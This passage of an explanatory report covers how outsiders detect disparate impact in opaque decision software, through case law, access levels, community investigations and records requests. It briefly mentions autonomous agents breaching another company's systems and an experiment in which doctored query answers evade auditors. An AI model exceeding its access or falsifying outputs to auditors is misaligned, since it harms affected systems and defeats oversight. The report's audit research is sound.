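# Identifying disparate impact in black-box decision systems

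## Disparate impact, and what makes a decision system a black box

Disparate impact occurs when a rule or system that is neutral on its face produces markedly worse outcomes for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. A protected group is one that discrimination law covers, such as people of one race or sex, or people with a disability. The idea developed in US employment law in the early 1970s, where it concerned diploma requirements and written tests. It now matters for software because employers, landlords, insurers, schools and public agencies buy programs that score or rank people, and use the scores to decide whom to hire, house, insure, investigate or pay. A program can leave one race worse off even if it has no field for race, because another variable, such as postcode, can stand in for race as a proxy.

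Checking for disparate impact is hard because the vendor, the company that builds and supplies the program, seldom shows how it works. The deployer, meaning the employer, landlord, agency or school that uses it on people, often does not know either. To everyone else the system is a black box, because they see only its inputs and outputs, or only its outputs.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

Disparate treatment, the more familiar wrong, means treating people differently because of their group. Both disparate treatment and disparate impact occurred at the power station in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The Dan River station in Draper, North Carolina, had 95 employees when the suit began, 14 of them Black. Duke Power openly practiced disparate treatment until 1965 by keeping Black workers in the Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid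 job in the four departments that employed only whites.

The company dropped the policy in 1965 and made a high-school diploma a condition of transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day the employment title of the Civil Rights Act took effect, it also began requiring new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests. Existing workers without a diploma could later qualify for transfer by passing two tests instead, but the pass marks were near the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

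A federal appeals court upheld these requirements because it found no racial purpose behind them. The Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the Act covers practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Duke Power had paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. The Court took this as a sign that the company meant no harm, but still ruled against it.

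Neither set of figures that the Court cited to show the effect describes Duke Power's own applicants. Census data for 1960 showed that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12% of Black men. In a separate matter, the federal agency that enforces the Act had found that 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers passed a battery that included the same two tests. A statewide census is a rough guide to who would apply at one plant, but the gaps were very wide.

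Even when a requirement produced a disparity, the employer could defend it by showing "business necessity", meaning a real connection to job performance. Duke Power had not meaningfully studied whether its requirements had that connection, and employees without diplomas were already doing the work well and winning promotion. Courts and Congress have since changed which side must prove what.

Under *Griggs*, the first half of a disparate impact case needs no evidence about anyone's state of mind, which is useful to someone who audits software. A landlord who picks a screening rule because it will keep out Black tenants commits disparate treatment, however neutral the rule looks. Another landlord may buy the same rule in good faith and send identical rejection letters. An outsider who has only the letters can still show whom the rule disadvantages. How much worse a group's outcomes must be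 is a matter of measurement, and one US rule of thumb is to scrutinize a selection process when a group's success rate falls below four-fifths of the most successful group's.

### The links of a decision system

A decision system is the whole chain of steps that produces a decision, and the model is only one of them. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a chain at a college that has bought an early warning system, software meant to identify students at risk of dropping out. The case is a composite based on fieldwork at a public college in Ontario.

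The chain starts with data, here the records of past students. Somebody then chooses a target variable, the quantity that the model learns to predict. The usual choice is completion of the programme, since a college can look it up, but a student who is likely to finish may still need help. The model turns each student's record into a score, and the system flags students whose scores cross a threshold. An interface shows the flags to staff. For example, an advisor opens a dashboard, finds forty names and decides how to work through them. The last link is the college's policy on what happens to flagged students and, just as important, to students without a flag, whom nobody contacts.

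One student in the case, newly arrived from abroad, is struggling with coursework in his third language. Most past international students completed their programmes, so the model scores him as likely to succeed. The advisor first learns of him when he fails to register for the winter term.

This harm is hard to attribute to one part of the system. The historical data led the model to score him wrongly, and the college lost him as a student because it contacted only those who were flagged. A vector of harm is a path like this one, by which a component, alone or together with others, produces a worse outcome for a group. A component is any part of the system that someone could change while leaving the others as they are. If the college met every first-semester student from abroad, this harm might well disappear, even though the model would be as wrong as before.

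Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view in *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, after reviewing 172 articles and frameworks. They argue that harm arises from how technical components interact with existing power relations. They also separate allocative harm, where a group loses out on resources or opportunities, from quality-of-service harm, where a product works less well for that group. Disparate impact in hiring or benefits is mostly allocative, but quality-of-service harm can lead to allocative harm. For example, an identity check that often fails on dark skin may result in a refused claim.

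The model itself may also have several parts. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur give an example in which hiring software sorts applicants into job categories, runs a different algorithm for each category, gives each person a score between 0 and 1, and applies a cut-off. If women do badly, the scoring or the earlier sorting may be at fault. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy point out more generally in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) that failures can start in data collection or in the connections between subsystems, where a test of the model alone will miss them.

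### Why outsiders, and often insiders, cannot see in

People use "black box" for several obstacles, and a method that overcomes one may not help with another. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* distinguishes between deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical skill in the people examining the system, and a difficulty inherent in machine learning. Buying a system from a vendor adds further obstacles.

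Trade secrecy is usually the first obstacle outsiders meet. Vendors argue that their models or data have commercial value because competitors do not have them, and legislators have often accommodated this argument in the same laws that call for audits. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes, nothing in the risk-assessment provision of California's consumer privacy law "shall require a business to divulge trade secrets". The EU's Digital Services Act likewise attaches confidentiality duties to the audits it requires.

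Contracts can also restrict the deployer. According to McConvey and colleagues, vendors' contracts generally forbid a college to inspect or modify the model. The college still has its own student data, the scores it receives and some freedom to choose the cut-off. To test how far a college could reduce disparities with these alone, they used 168,550 student records and a research model in place of a vendor's, and tried six methods of adjusting the scores. The methods shifted errors between groups but did not consistently reduce the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already better off, because the researchers' implementations used group size to decide which groups were disadvantaged. The study covered one college and simulated the contract terms, so its results are only suggestive. Unlike with a trade-secret claim, the deployer agreed to the contract and can ask for better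 terms in the next one.

Even if every vendor published everything, decision systems would still be technically complex, because a model can combine many inputs in ways that its own developers cannot explain simply. Some of this complexity comes from product choices. The data scientists at the Ontario college built their predictive models on a commercial platform that selects algorithms automatically. They reported that they could see little of its steps and could not adjust the algorithms it picked.

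Sometimes the records needed to examine a decision do not exist, so a court order cannot produce them. The vendor may have switched off a log, never built one, or never built the function that would tell staff why a score is high. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, observe that systems rarely store the evidence closest to a decision, such as the exact material the model was given. Vendors also update models without notice, so a test in June may reach a different model from the one that made the decision in March. Demographic data can be missing too. New York City's rules for audits of hiring software do not let auditors infer an applicant's race or sex, so applicants whose employer never recorded it are left out of that part of the analysis.

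Some deployers know little about the systems they bought. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) cite a study by Brauneis and Goodman, who sent open-records requests to 42 US agencies and found that the agencies had no access to basic facts about their own systems, such as the training data or the inputs. Local and state governments have since tried to get this information through a standard form that asks vendors 23 open-ended questions. Kuehnert and colleagues read 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people from governments and vendors. Many vendors treated the form as marketing, and their answers often lacked the detail on design and testing that a buyer would need. The coalition behind the form mainly checks that vendors have filled it in, and leaves each government to judge the quality of the answers. An auditor may therefore learn very little about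 a system from the form, even when the form is all the agency has.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, and adds "outside-the-box" access to documents and other information about how a developer built and deployed the system. For decision systems, it helps to split black-box access by whether someone can choose the inputs. *AI Auditing and the Access Question* (Cen and Alur) defines black-box access as the ability to submit chosen inputs to a system and observe the outputs, but a person whose benefits have stopped can see only the output in her own case and perhaps a neighbour's.

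| Access | What the auditor has | Who commonly has it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Scores or decisions for people already in the system | Affected people, journalists |
| Black-box, with queries | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Outside researchers |
| Grey-box | Part of the inner workings, or the logs and settings around the model | Deployers, some hired auditors |
| White-box | The whole model, including its parameters | The vendor's own staff |
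| Documents | Code, design papers, training data, internal test results | The vendor, and in part the deployer |

Writers use the terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count deployment logs as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues class deployment details as "outside-the-box" access. Vadlamani and colleagues treat regulators as having grey- or white-box access, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe the regulator who arrives after an incident as the typical black-box investigator. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor had access to.

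In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used small classifiers they had trained to test how much the level of access matters. In one task, a second program (the auditor) estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, across 1,650 classifiers. Access to the classifier's internal layers cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor was large enough to use them. Internal access helped little because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the auditor can estimate it from outputs alone.

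Their second task gave the opposite result. A dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the auditor had to spot the swap. With only the yes-or-no output, the auditor did no better than chance, however many queries it had, but it improved as it saw more of the model. These were toy classifiers with five inputs each, much simpler than a benefits agency's system, but the contrast probably carries over. An outsider can measure a disparity from outputs if there are enough of them and they are genuine, but may not be able to tell from outputs alone whether a vendor has doctored them.

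Tracing the disparity to its source is even harder. Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor with only black-box access cannot study a system's components separately, or even learn what they are. Documents can provide some of this information, but a design paper cannot establish how the system in use behaves, because the same training data can yield models that differ widely in fairness, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* stresses.

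### Who does the audit

A first-party audit is a company's examination of its own product. Sources define second and third parties differently. In the conventional scheme, which Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Outsider Oversight*, the second party is the other side of a contract, such as a city that tests software it is buying, or someone that side hires. A third party is an ostensibly independent body engaged to do the audit, and the company being audited may pay for it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) instead counts anyone under contract to the developer as a second party and requires a third party to have no contract with the developer. A consultancy that a vendor hires to check its hiring software can thus be a third party in the conventional scheme and a second party in the 2024 one.

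The stricter meaning of "third-party auditor" is safer for a reader deciding how far to trust a result. It requires that the auditor neither built nor uses the system, and takes no money from those who did or do. Few audits sold as third-party would qualify. In most "third-party" algorithmic audits today, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), the auditor is a separate organisation paid by the audited body. The findings may still be accurate, but paying for the audit can give the company some control over what is published.

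Journalists, academics and civil-society groups easily meet the strict test, and Raji and colleagues credit them with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic harm, though by convention their work does not count as auditing. The same goes for community investigations, which are started or led by people the system affects. These independent investigators usually have limited access to the system, which places them in the top rows of the table. They tend to run what the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* calls a bias audit, a narrow test of one hypothesis about inputs and outputs. An audit that finds no bias by sex, for example, does not show whether the same system disadvantages people by race. A regulatory inspection covers the whole system and the organisation around it, and needs legal powers or the deployer's cooperation.

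### An invented example: the benefits office

A benefits office buys fraud-scoring software from a vendor and runs it on all 10,000 of its recipients, 2,000 from a minority group and 8,000 from the majority. The software flags some recipients, caseworkers choose which of the flagged cases to investigate, and the office stops payments after some of the investigations. The office can count what happens at each stage, but it cannot see how the software calculates a score.

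| Stage | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients scored | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Flagged by the score | 400 | 800 |
| Investigated by caseworkers | 240 | 320 |
| Payments stopped | 120 | 160 |

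## Learning from affected people where to look

When a benefits office stops someone's payments, they get a letter, perhaps after a visit from an investigator. The letter might not mention a fraud score, and the recipient has no reason to know that the office bought scoring software or who sold it. Outside investigations often begin with a few people in this position, before anyone can say which system harmed them or whether one was involved.

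### Finding the system

Complaints usually reach people who are not looking for software, such as legal-aid lawyers, social workers or tenants' unions. One complaint could be about a clerical error, but twenty about the same kind of decision, starting around the same month with no new law to explain them, suggest that something in the process changed. In Arkansas, legal-aid lawyers came across a home-care algorithm through disabled clients whose hours of help had suddenly dropped.

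Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (December 2025) is a good guide to current practice at this stage and draws on the organisation's investigations of government systems. It advises investigators to ask people for copies of official letters about their cases, because some show that the agency automated the decision. It also recommends interviewing front-line workers, who may know how the process worked before the agency introduced the software.

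Public documents can supply the vendor's name. Governments often have to publish tenders, which describe what an agency wanted to buy. Digital strategies, loan agreements with bodies such as the World Bank, and vendors' own marketing can add details. Amnesty suggests collecting a vendor's job adverts to learn how the company is organised. The deployer's adverts may be more useful, since an agency hiring a fraud analyst may name the software the analyst will operate. None of this proves that the system is running today, because agencies sometimes shelve what they buy.

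Investigators can also send out many records requests and see what comes back. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, sent more than 100 early in its work on welfare algorithms. In some countries, even asking about a system can endanger people, and Amnesty advises dropping the project if nobody can reduce that risk.

Who chooses the system to investigate affects what the investigation finds. The first step in Eticas Foundation's *Community-led AI Audits* is to work out with residents which system is harming or worrying them. Amnesty recommends talking to as many communities as possible at the start, because researchers arrive with fixed ideas about who suffers and how. Its work on Serbia's welfare system began when the Serbian rights group A11 Initiative and others asked for help.

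### Turning testimony into a hypothesis

Suppose a legal-aid clinic has twelve clients whose payments the benefits office stopped within four months. Nine belong to the minority. Seven had moved house in the past year, and one remembers a caseworker saying that the computer had picked her. The clients think the system is biased against them. They may be right, but their claim is too broad for any record to confirm or refute.

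The interviewer should first separate events from explanations, recording dates, letters, recent changes in the client's life and the caseworker's exact words in one column and the client's theory in another. It also helps to sort the harms by type. Shelby and colleagues list representational harms, interpersonal harms and harms to society as a whole, in addition to allocative and quality-of-service harms. A client may describe several of these in one conversation, but comparing who lost payments will capture only the allocative harm.

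The next step is to choose which decision to examine. Clients are most affected by the stopped payments, but the disparity may arise earlier, in the flags or in the caseworkers' choices. The comparison group here should be majority recipients of the same benefit, since people who never claimed it could not have lost it.

The clinic can then name a component it suspects. Seven clients had moved, so perhaps the score counts changes of address and minority recipients move more often. The hypothesis becomes that *the software flags minority recipients more often than majority recipients because its score counts changes of address*. Other components could have produced the same twelve cases, so the clinic should also list those and the record that would test each.

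| Suspected component | Record to ask for | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The score counts changes of address | List of inputs; flags by group and number of moves | Address history is not an input, or people who moved get no more flags than others |
| Caseworkers favour minority cases when choosing whom to investigate | Flagged and investigated cases, by group | Caseworkers investigate the same share of each group's flagged cases |
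| The office holds out-of-date addresses | A sample of files, compared with where people live | Errors are no more common for minority recipients |
| No software at all: tips from neighbours start the cases | The recorded reason for opening each case | Few cases began with a tip |

The clinic should fill in the last column before any records arrive, because it is easy to read support into almost any document afterwards. The explanation in the last row is a serious possibility. Danish authorities run fraud-control algorithms on benefit recipients' merged data, but Amnesty International found that this data accounted for only 30% of fraud investigations. Municipal reassessments, reports from other authorities and anonymous tips can also put a recipient under scrutiny.

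Sometimes testimony is almost enough to identify the component to test. Since March 2022, Serbia's Social Card registry has combined data on welfare applicants from official databases. A social worker told Amnesty that staff used to know when such data was wrong or out of date, especially for Roma and other marginalised people. For example, if someone in extreme poverty had several cars registered in their name, staff knew the cars had been sold for scrap or were long gone. The registry does not contain that knowledge. An investigator can hypothesise that outdated vehicle data leads to Roma applicants being refused assistance or losing it, and test this by checking whether the registered cars still exist.

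Serbia's labour ministry replied that the law treats no group differently and that it may use "true and accurate data". That answers an accusation of disparate treatment, but not the question of disparate impact raised by the scrap cars. The social worker's account does not establish how many people lost assistance this way, which only case records could show.

### The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition

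The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition is a community group based in Skid Row, a poor district of downtown Los Angeles. Its co-founder Hamid Khan described its methods in an interview, *Police Surveillance in Los Angeles* (Khan and Ugarte, 2023). Before going public, the founders spent six to eight months on the streets and in focus groups with homeless people, day laborers, undocumented immigrants and others, asking how they thought about surveillance. When the group later took up predictive policing, members met without lawyers and listed what they wanted to know, such as where the money came from and who else was involved. Those questions led them to request the grant proposal the police had sent to the Department of Justice.

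They were investigating two programs. PredPol, a commercial product, used the place, time and type of past crimes to predict where crime was likely on a given day. Operation LASER, which the police had designed with a research partner, marked out zones for extra patrols and kept lists of "chronic offenders". Under the original rules, a person got five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a past handgun arrest, and a violent crime on their record, plus one point for each "quality police contact" in the previous two years. Each police area was supposed to list the twelve people with the most points.

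The coalition published its report, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, in May 2018. According to The Intercept (2018), the report drew on a survey of 300 residents, focus groups, and police documents the coalition obtained through a records request and a lawsuit. In the survey, 76% of respondents said the police had never stopped them, while 2% reported being stopped at least 11 times a week. Two percent of 300 is about six people, so the survey is weak evidence of how concentrated stops were across the city. It also cannot connect those stops to either program.

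The documents were much stronger evidence. They showed that an analyst decided which people's records were "relevant" before any software calculated a score, and that officers had instructions to look for chances to stop the people on the list. A deputy chief told The Intercept that people came off the list if officers did not stop them. This may have created a feedback loop, in which the list prompted stops that kept people on it. Police staff later said that only contacts involving a gun earned a point, but no document the department produced defined the term.

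At police commission meetings, the coalition also argued that one component, parole and gang data, served as a proxy for race, while the department maintained that it did not use race directly, according to KFI AM 640's *LAPD Chief to Outline New Data Policies* (2019). The coalition had asked for an official review, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*. The commission ordered one after a public hearing in July 2018, and the department suspended the chronic offender program in August.

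The commission's Office of the Inspector General published its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* in March 2019. The database had no field for race, so reviewers looked up the race of each of the 233 people on the active list. Of these, 53% were Latino, 31% Black and 15% white. Among people arrested for serious violent crimes from 2012 to 2018, the shares were 49%, 34% and 12%, which the reviewers considered roughly similar.

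The coalition compares the list with the city's population, which is less than a tenth Black. By that measure, the program singled out Black residents at more than three times their share. The right comparison depends on what the list measured. Violent-crime arrests would be a fair comparison if the program had reliably identified people with many such arrests. But 44% of the people with detailed scores had one or none, so the arrest figures are a poor defence of the list.

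The review also complicated the coalition's theory about proxies. Reviewers visited eight police areas. Five took names from officers informally, and two did not use the points at all. Any disparity in those two areas must have come from people's choices rather than the formula. According to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019), analysts rather than computers decided where to send more officers, so people's choices may also have caused any disparity in the zones.

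Some of the coalition's own figures need careful reading. *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, its essay for the LPE Project, says nearly half of those targeted were Black, compared with 31% in the official count of active cases, but the two figures may cover different lists. The essay also says a fifth of the "chronic offenders" had no prior arrests or police contact. The Office of the Inspector General did find that 112 of the 637 people in the database had zero points, but apparently because some areas had never calculated points, so a zero is not evidence of a clean record.

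The police ended LASER in April 2019, saying that its data was inconsistent, and dropped PredPol a year later. The day before the decision to end LASER, the chief argued that the programs had brought the lowest crime rates in years. The coalition saw the end of the programs as only a partial victory, because it wanted to abolish such policing and the department soon announced a new data-driven framework. Khan regards auditing and oversight as cover for the police. An outside auditor who wants to work with a community group should find out early whether the group wants a fairer system or no system, because an audit that leads to a repaired formula may be a defeat for a group that wants the system abolished.

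### Pooling pay records

Gig workers can see their own pay but not anyone else's, so a single worker cannot tell a bad week from a change in the pay formula. Shipt, a grocery-delivery company owned by Target, used to pay $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value. During 2020 it moved workers to an unpublished formula. Many complained of lower pay, and the company replied that average base pay was consistent overall and slightly higher in some markets, according to Coworker.org's *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (2020).

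Workers began sending screenshots of their pay histories to organisers, who typed each order into a spreadsheet. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes the chatbot that replaced the typing, the Shipt Calculator, which read screenshots sent by text message. The organisers helped write the bot's messages and, after talking to workers one to one, chose the research questions jointly with the researchers.

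The researchers did not need the new formula because they compared each order's actual pay with what the old rule would have paid. For one $187.55 order in their data, the old rule would have paid $5 + 0.075 × $187.55 = $19.07, but the worker received $14.00, a loss of $5.07. They assumed that any order whose pay did not match the old rule came under the new one.

The cleaned data covered 5,271 orders from 140 workers. The average worker gained $0.57 per order, yet 41% of workers earned less than before, and half of those lost at least 10%. The same people tended to lose week after week. The company's claim about averages was therefore compatible with the workers' complaints. Workers announced a three-day boycott for October 2020 and demanded a return to transparent pay.

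The project did not establish disparate impact. The bot collected pay and location but not race, sex or disability, and the researchers found no pattern by state. A similar project could ask volunteers for demographic details and test whether the people whose pay fell came disproportionately from one group, though it would then hold more sensitive data. Reading errors can also distort the results. The software sometimes dropped a digit and read a $16 order as $6, which looks exactly like a pay cut, so the researchers removed orders whose figures did not add up.

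The non-profit Worker Info Exchange obtains pay data differently, by helping drivers request the records companies hold on them. It worked with University of Oxford researchers on *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber in which drivers pooled the records they received. In the year after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, its median cut of fares rose, and on some trips it kept as much as 50%. A spokesman responded that such rates were "not the case when averaged out over the week". This dispute resembles the one at Shipt, and again a weekly average cannot show what happened on particular trips. Calacci and Pentland caution that company records cover only what the company chose to collect.

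*FairFare* (2025) describes a web application that collects ride and pay data from drivers' accounts with their permission. Labor organisers asked for this because an earlier effort had relied on screenshots. They also wanted combined figures that lawmakers would find credible, because the tool supported a campaign for pay transparency in Colorado. It collected 76,625 rides from 45 drivers and estimated the platforms' share of fares at about 30%. An average of about 1,700 rides per driver documents these drivers' pay well, but they are a small sample of the state's drivers.

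### Users who test a product together

Some systems let anyone submit an input and see the result. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic cropping seemed to favour white faces. They posted pictures containing one Black and one white face, swapped the faces' positions and compared the image previews. Twitter reconsidered the algorithm and changed how the site used it. When users find, examine and try to correct a system's harmful behaviour in the course of ordinary use, researchers call it everyday algorithm auditing. DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024), in *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power*, include such auditing among the responses they found in 96 documented cases of people acting against algorithmic harm.

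In another of their cases, Booking.com users who disliked how the site calculated hotel ratings changed their own scores to get the result they wanted, and found that no input could produce a rating below 2.5. They had discovered a property of the scoring rule from outside the system. Like many findings of this kind, it had nothing to do with a protected group.

Users can seldom test a benefits system this way, because a claimant cannot submit ten versions of her application. The method suits consumer products with quick, visible outputs, and it works better when people coordinate, since scattered examples are easy to dismiss as coincidence. Drawing on work with educators in Hawai'i, *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) concludes that auditing tools should treat auditing as community work, not as a task for isolated individuals. The success rate of such efforts is unknown.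 DeVrio and colleagues did not try to rate effectiveness, and documented cases probably over-represent those that attracted attention. Even successful efforts may not have lasting effects; Elon Musk, for example, disbanded Twitter's AI ethics team after buying the company.

### What a statistical audit can miss

The scrap cars in Serbia could mislead a statistician who had never met a Roma family. To be fair to the ministry, she might compare Roma applicants only with other applicants who have the same number of registered cars. If the cars are the reason for the refusals, the disparity will shrink or disappear from her results, because this comparison treats the error as a legitimate difference between the groups. The social worker's knowledge would have kept her from making that adjustment.

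Decision records also leave out people who never reached a decision. Amnesty found that many marginalised people in Serbia have low literacy and struggle to keep their paperwork current or to appeal when they lose assistance. People who give up before applying do not appear in the refusal rate, but investigators can find them through interviews if they look beyond the agency's list of applicants.

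Affected people may also object to something that no error rate measures. Facial recognition could become equally accurate for every race while police use it mainly in Black neighbourhoods. Residents would notice the cameras, but an accuracy test would not show who was being watched.

### Weaknesses of this evidence, and replies

People who complain are not a random sample of those the system harmed. The benefits office stopped payments for 120 of its 2,000 minority recipients (6%) and 160 of its 8,000 majority recipients (2%). If a tenth of the affected minority recipients and a quarter of the affected majority recipients trusted the legal-aid clinic enough to visit, it would see 12 minority clients and 40 majority clients. Its caseload would be 23% minority, close to the 20% minority share of all recipients, and the threefold disparity would go unnoticed. If half of the affected minority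 recipients and a tenth of the affected majority recipients visited instead, the clinic would see 60 minority clients and 16 majority clients, and the disparity would look fifteenfold relative to group size.

A caseload can suggest where to look but cannot show how large a disparity is, and an absence of complaints proves little. Interviewing a wider range of people helps an investigator find more mechanisms, but calculating a rate requires records covering everyone the system assessed.

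Some designs reduce the problem without such records. The Shipt study compared each worker's pay with what the same orders would have earned before, so differences between volunteers and other workers could not create a false pay cut. They could still distort the 41%, because workers who had lost money had more reason to take part. The volunteers' average pay did not fall, which is somewhat reassuring and fits the company's statement about average base pay. Volunteers can also record something other than their own experience. Amnesty asked more than 7,000 people to find cameras in Street View images of New York City. In the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens, areas with a higher share of residents from racialised communities had more cameras compatible with facial recognition. Who volunteered matters much less here, as long as they covered the whole area and counted consistently.

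A second weakness is that people seldom know that software judged them. A rejected job applicant may never learn that a program ranked her 400th. Interviewers can get around this by asking about events, such as what arrived in the post and what the caseworker typed, and using documents to establish whether an algorithm was involved. It also helps to teach people what to look for. LSE's *Stop LAPD Spying Coalition* describes how the group shows residents photographs of licence-plate readers so that they can recognise them on their own streets. People also sometimes blame a computer for a decision that a person made. The clinic's table guards against this by including caseworkers and neighbours in its list of possible causes.

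The work also falls on people who have already been harmed, usually without pay. The Eticas Foundation objects to leaving individual users to build a case, because they may lack the technical knowledge and the most excluded communities may have no digital access. Its solution is to pair community members with auditors and combine participatory research with quantitative methods. Trained auditors then handle the statistics, but community members still give up their time and may have to relive a bad experience. Paying them would be the most direct remedy.

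Good tools can at least reduce the burden. In return for their data, the Shipt Calculator showed each contributor how much they earned per order and how this compared with pay under the old formula. Nearly half of the contributors submitted data on only one day, so a project that needs volunteers to contribute for months is likely to lose many of them. Workers' need for technical help is harder to reduce. When Calacci and Pentland wrote about the tool, no worker group had adopted it without a researcher's involvement, and workers still did not own the data they had supplied.

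## Getting records when the vendor refuses

The legal-aid clinic has a hypothesis about changes of address and a list of records that would test it. The vendor will probably refuse to explain its formula, but the benefits office has its own records of flags, investigations and stopped payments. The clinic can use those records to check whether the system flags the minority disproportionately, without seeing the formula. It therefore makes sense to request the benefits office's records before asking the vendor for the model.

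### Routes to the evidence

| Route | What it can yield | Usual pace | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom-of-information request | A public body's contracts, manuals and decision records | Weeks if the agency cooperates, months or years with appeals | Exemptions for trade secrets and privacy; records the agency never had |
| Individual's data-access request | One person's data, sometimes with an explanation of the score | A month under EU law, longer in a dispute | Trade-secret claims, incomplete answers |
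| Data donation | Many people's records, pooled | Weeks or months of recruiting | Unrepresentative volunteers, pressure from the company |
| Scraping | Public outputs in bulk | Days or weeks | Terms of service, technical blocks, computer-misuse law |
| Court disclosure | Internal documents and data, sometimes code | Months to years | Cost, and the need for a lawsuit |
| Regulator's inquiry | Records on everyone the system assessed | Often years | Regulators with few staff or other priorities |
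| Research agreement | Data, or permission to query the model | As long as the negotiation takes | Terms set by the company |
| Audit clause in a contract | Whatever the clause lists | Short, if the clause exists | Contracts signed without one |

Freedom-of-information laws apply to a benefits office but not to a private landlord. Requests under these laws can produce excellent data. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica used a public records request to get individual records, including scores, for its investigation of COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) cite this case but note that public bodies rarely share information about their decision-making algorithms despite such laws. The UK government stopped using a biased immigration algorithm in 2020 after a legal challenge and never released further information about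 it.

A requester should list the contract, the input list, the staff manual and the decision records separately, so that a valid refusal of one does not block the others. Agencies generally have to release records they hold but not compile new ones. If the benefits office has never counted flags by group, the clinic should ask for the case records with names removed. On appeal, it can ask which exemption covers each item and offer to accept totals where the office objects to releasing individual records.

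People can also use data-access requests to get their records from private companies, at least where a law like the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. One person's file cannot show a disparity, so investigators have to pool many files, as the Uber drivers did. Pooled files have the same self-selection problem as other volunteered data.

Court disclosure, called discovery in the US, can compel a vendor to release records it would not hand over on request. Researchers used court orders to obtain individual records on US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's risk-assessment tool, and the applicants suing a hiring-software vendor in *Mobley v. Workday* are also relying on disclosure. Regulators may have similar powers without needing a lawsuit, but Zaccour and colleagues note that data-protection authorities may lack the resources for technical audits and usually choose other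 kinds of investigation. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data and requires companies to justify any refusal, but it covers only very large online platforms and search engines, so it excludes most hiring and benefits software.

Agreements can give deeper access than any of these methods. Researchers working with a hospital found racial bias in software that assigned patients to health programmes, and were able to help correct it. The hiring company pymetrics also opened its system to academics under an agreement. But a company's terms can be very restrictive. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything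 non-public from their report. An auditor should settle the right to publish before starting work.

Goyal and colleagues also suggest trading one kind of access for another. If a vendor will not show the model's internals, the auditor can ask for more queries instead. Their experiments suggest that this trade works well for measuring a gap between groups but poorly for catching doctored answers.

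A deployer has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. It can require the vendor to keep every score with its date and model version, to let the deployer run test cases, and to allow an independent auditor to see the results.

### Trade-secret refusals and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Companies have often answered requests for an explanation by claiming trade secrecy. The EU Court of Justice limited this defence in February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*. According to Inside Privacy's *CJEU clarifies GDPR rights on automated decision making and trade secrets*, a mobile phone company had refused a contract to a customer, CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The credit firm gave only limited explanations, citing trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally restricted access where business secrets were at stake (Antunes, 2025).

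The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. As the legal site datenrecht.ch summarises the ruling, the explanation must be good enough for the person to contest the decision. The company must say which personal data it used and how; a bare formula or a list of every calculation step is not enough. It also cannot withhold everything by citing trade secrets. A court or data-protection authority must weigh the interests in each case, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that companies may have to show the algorithm to that body so it can decide what the individual receives.

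This could help the clinic because a client can ask whether and how the software used her address history. The answer would test the first row of the clinic's table of suspected components. If the vendor calls the answer secret, she can ask it to give the material to the authority instead.

An auditor cannot establish a disparity through this ruling alone, because it gives a person an explanation of her own case but no records of anyone else's. The right applies only to decisions made solely by automated means, and the benefits office could argue that caseworkers choose whom to investigate. An earlier judgment of the same court, *SCHUFA* (2023), weakens that argument because it treated automated credit scoring as a decision in its own right. The process is also slow. The Vienna court sent its questions in early 2022 and waited three years for answers.

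### Legal risks of scraping and testing

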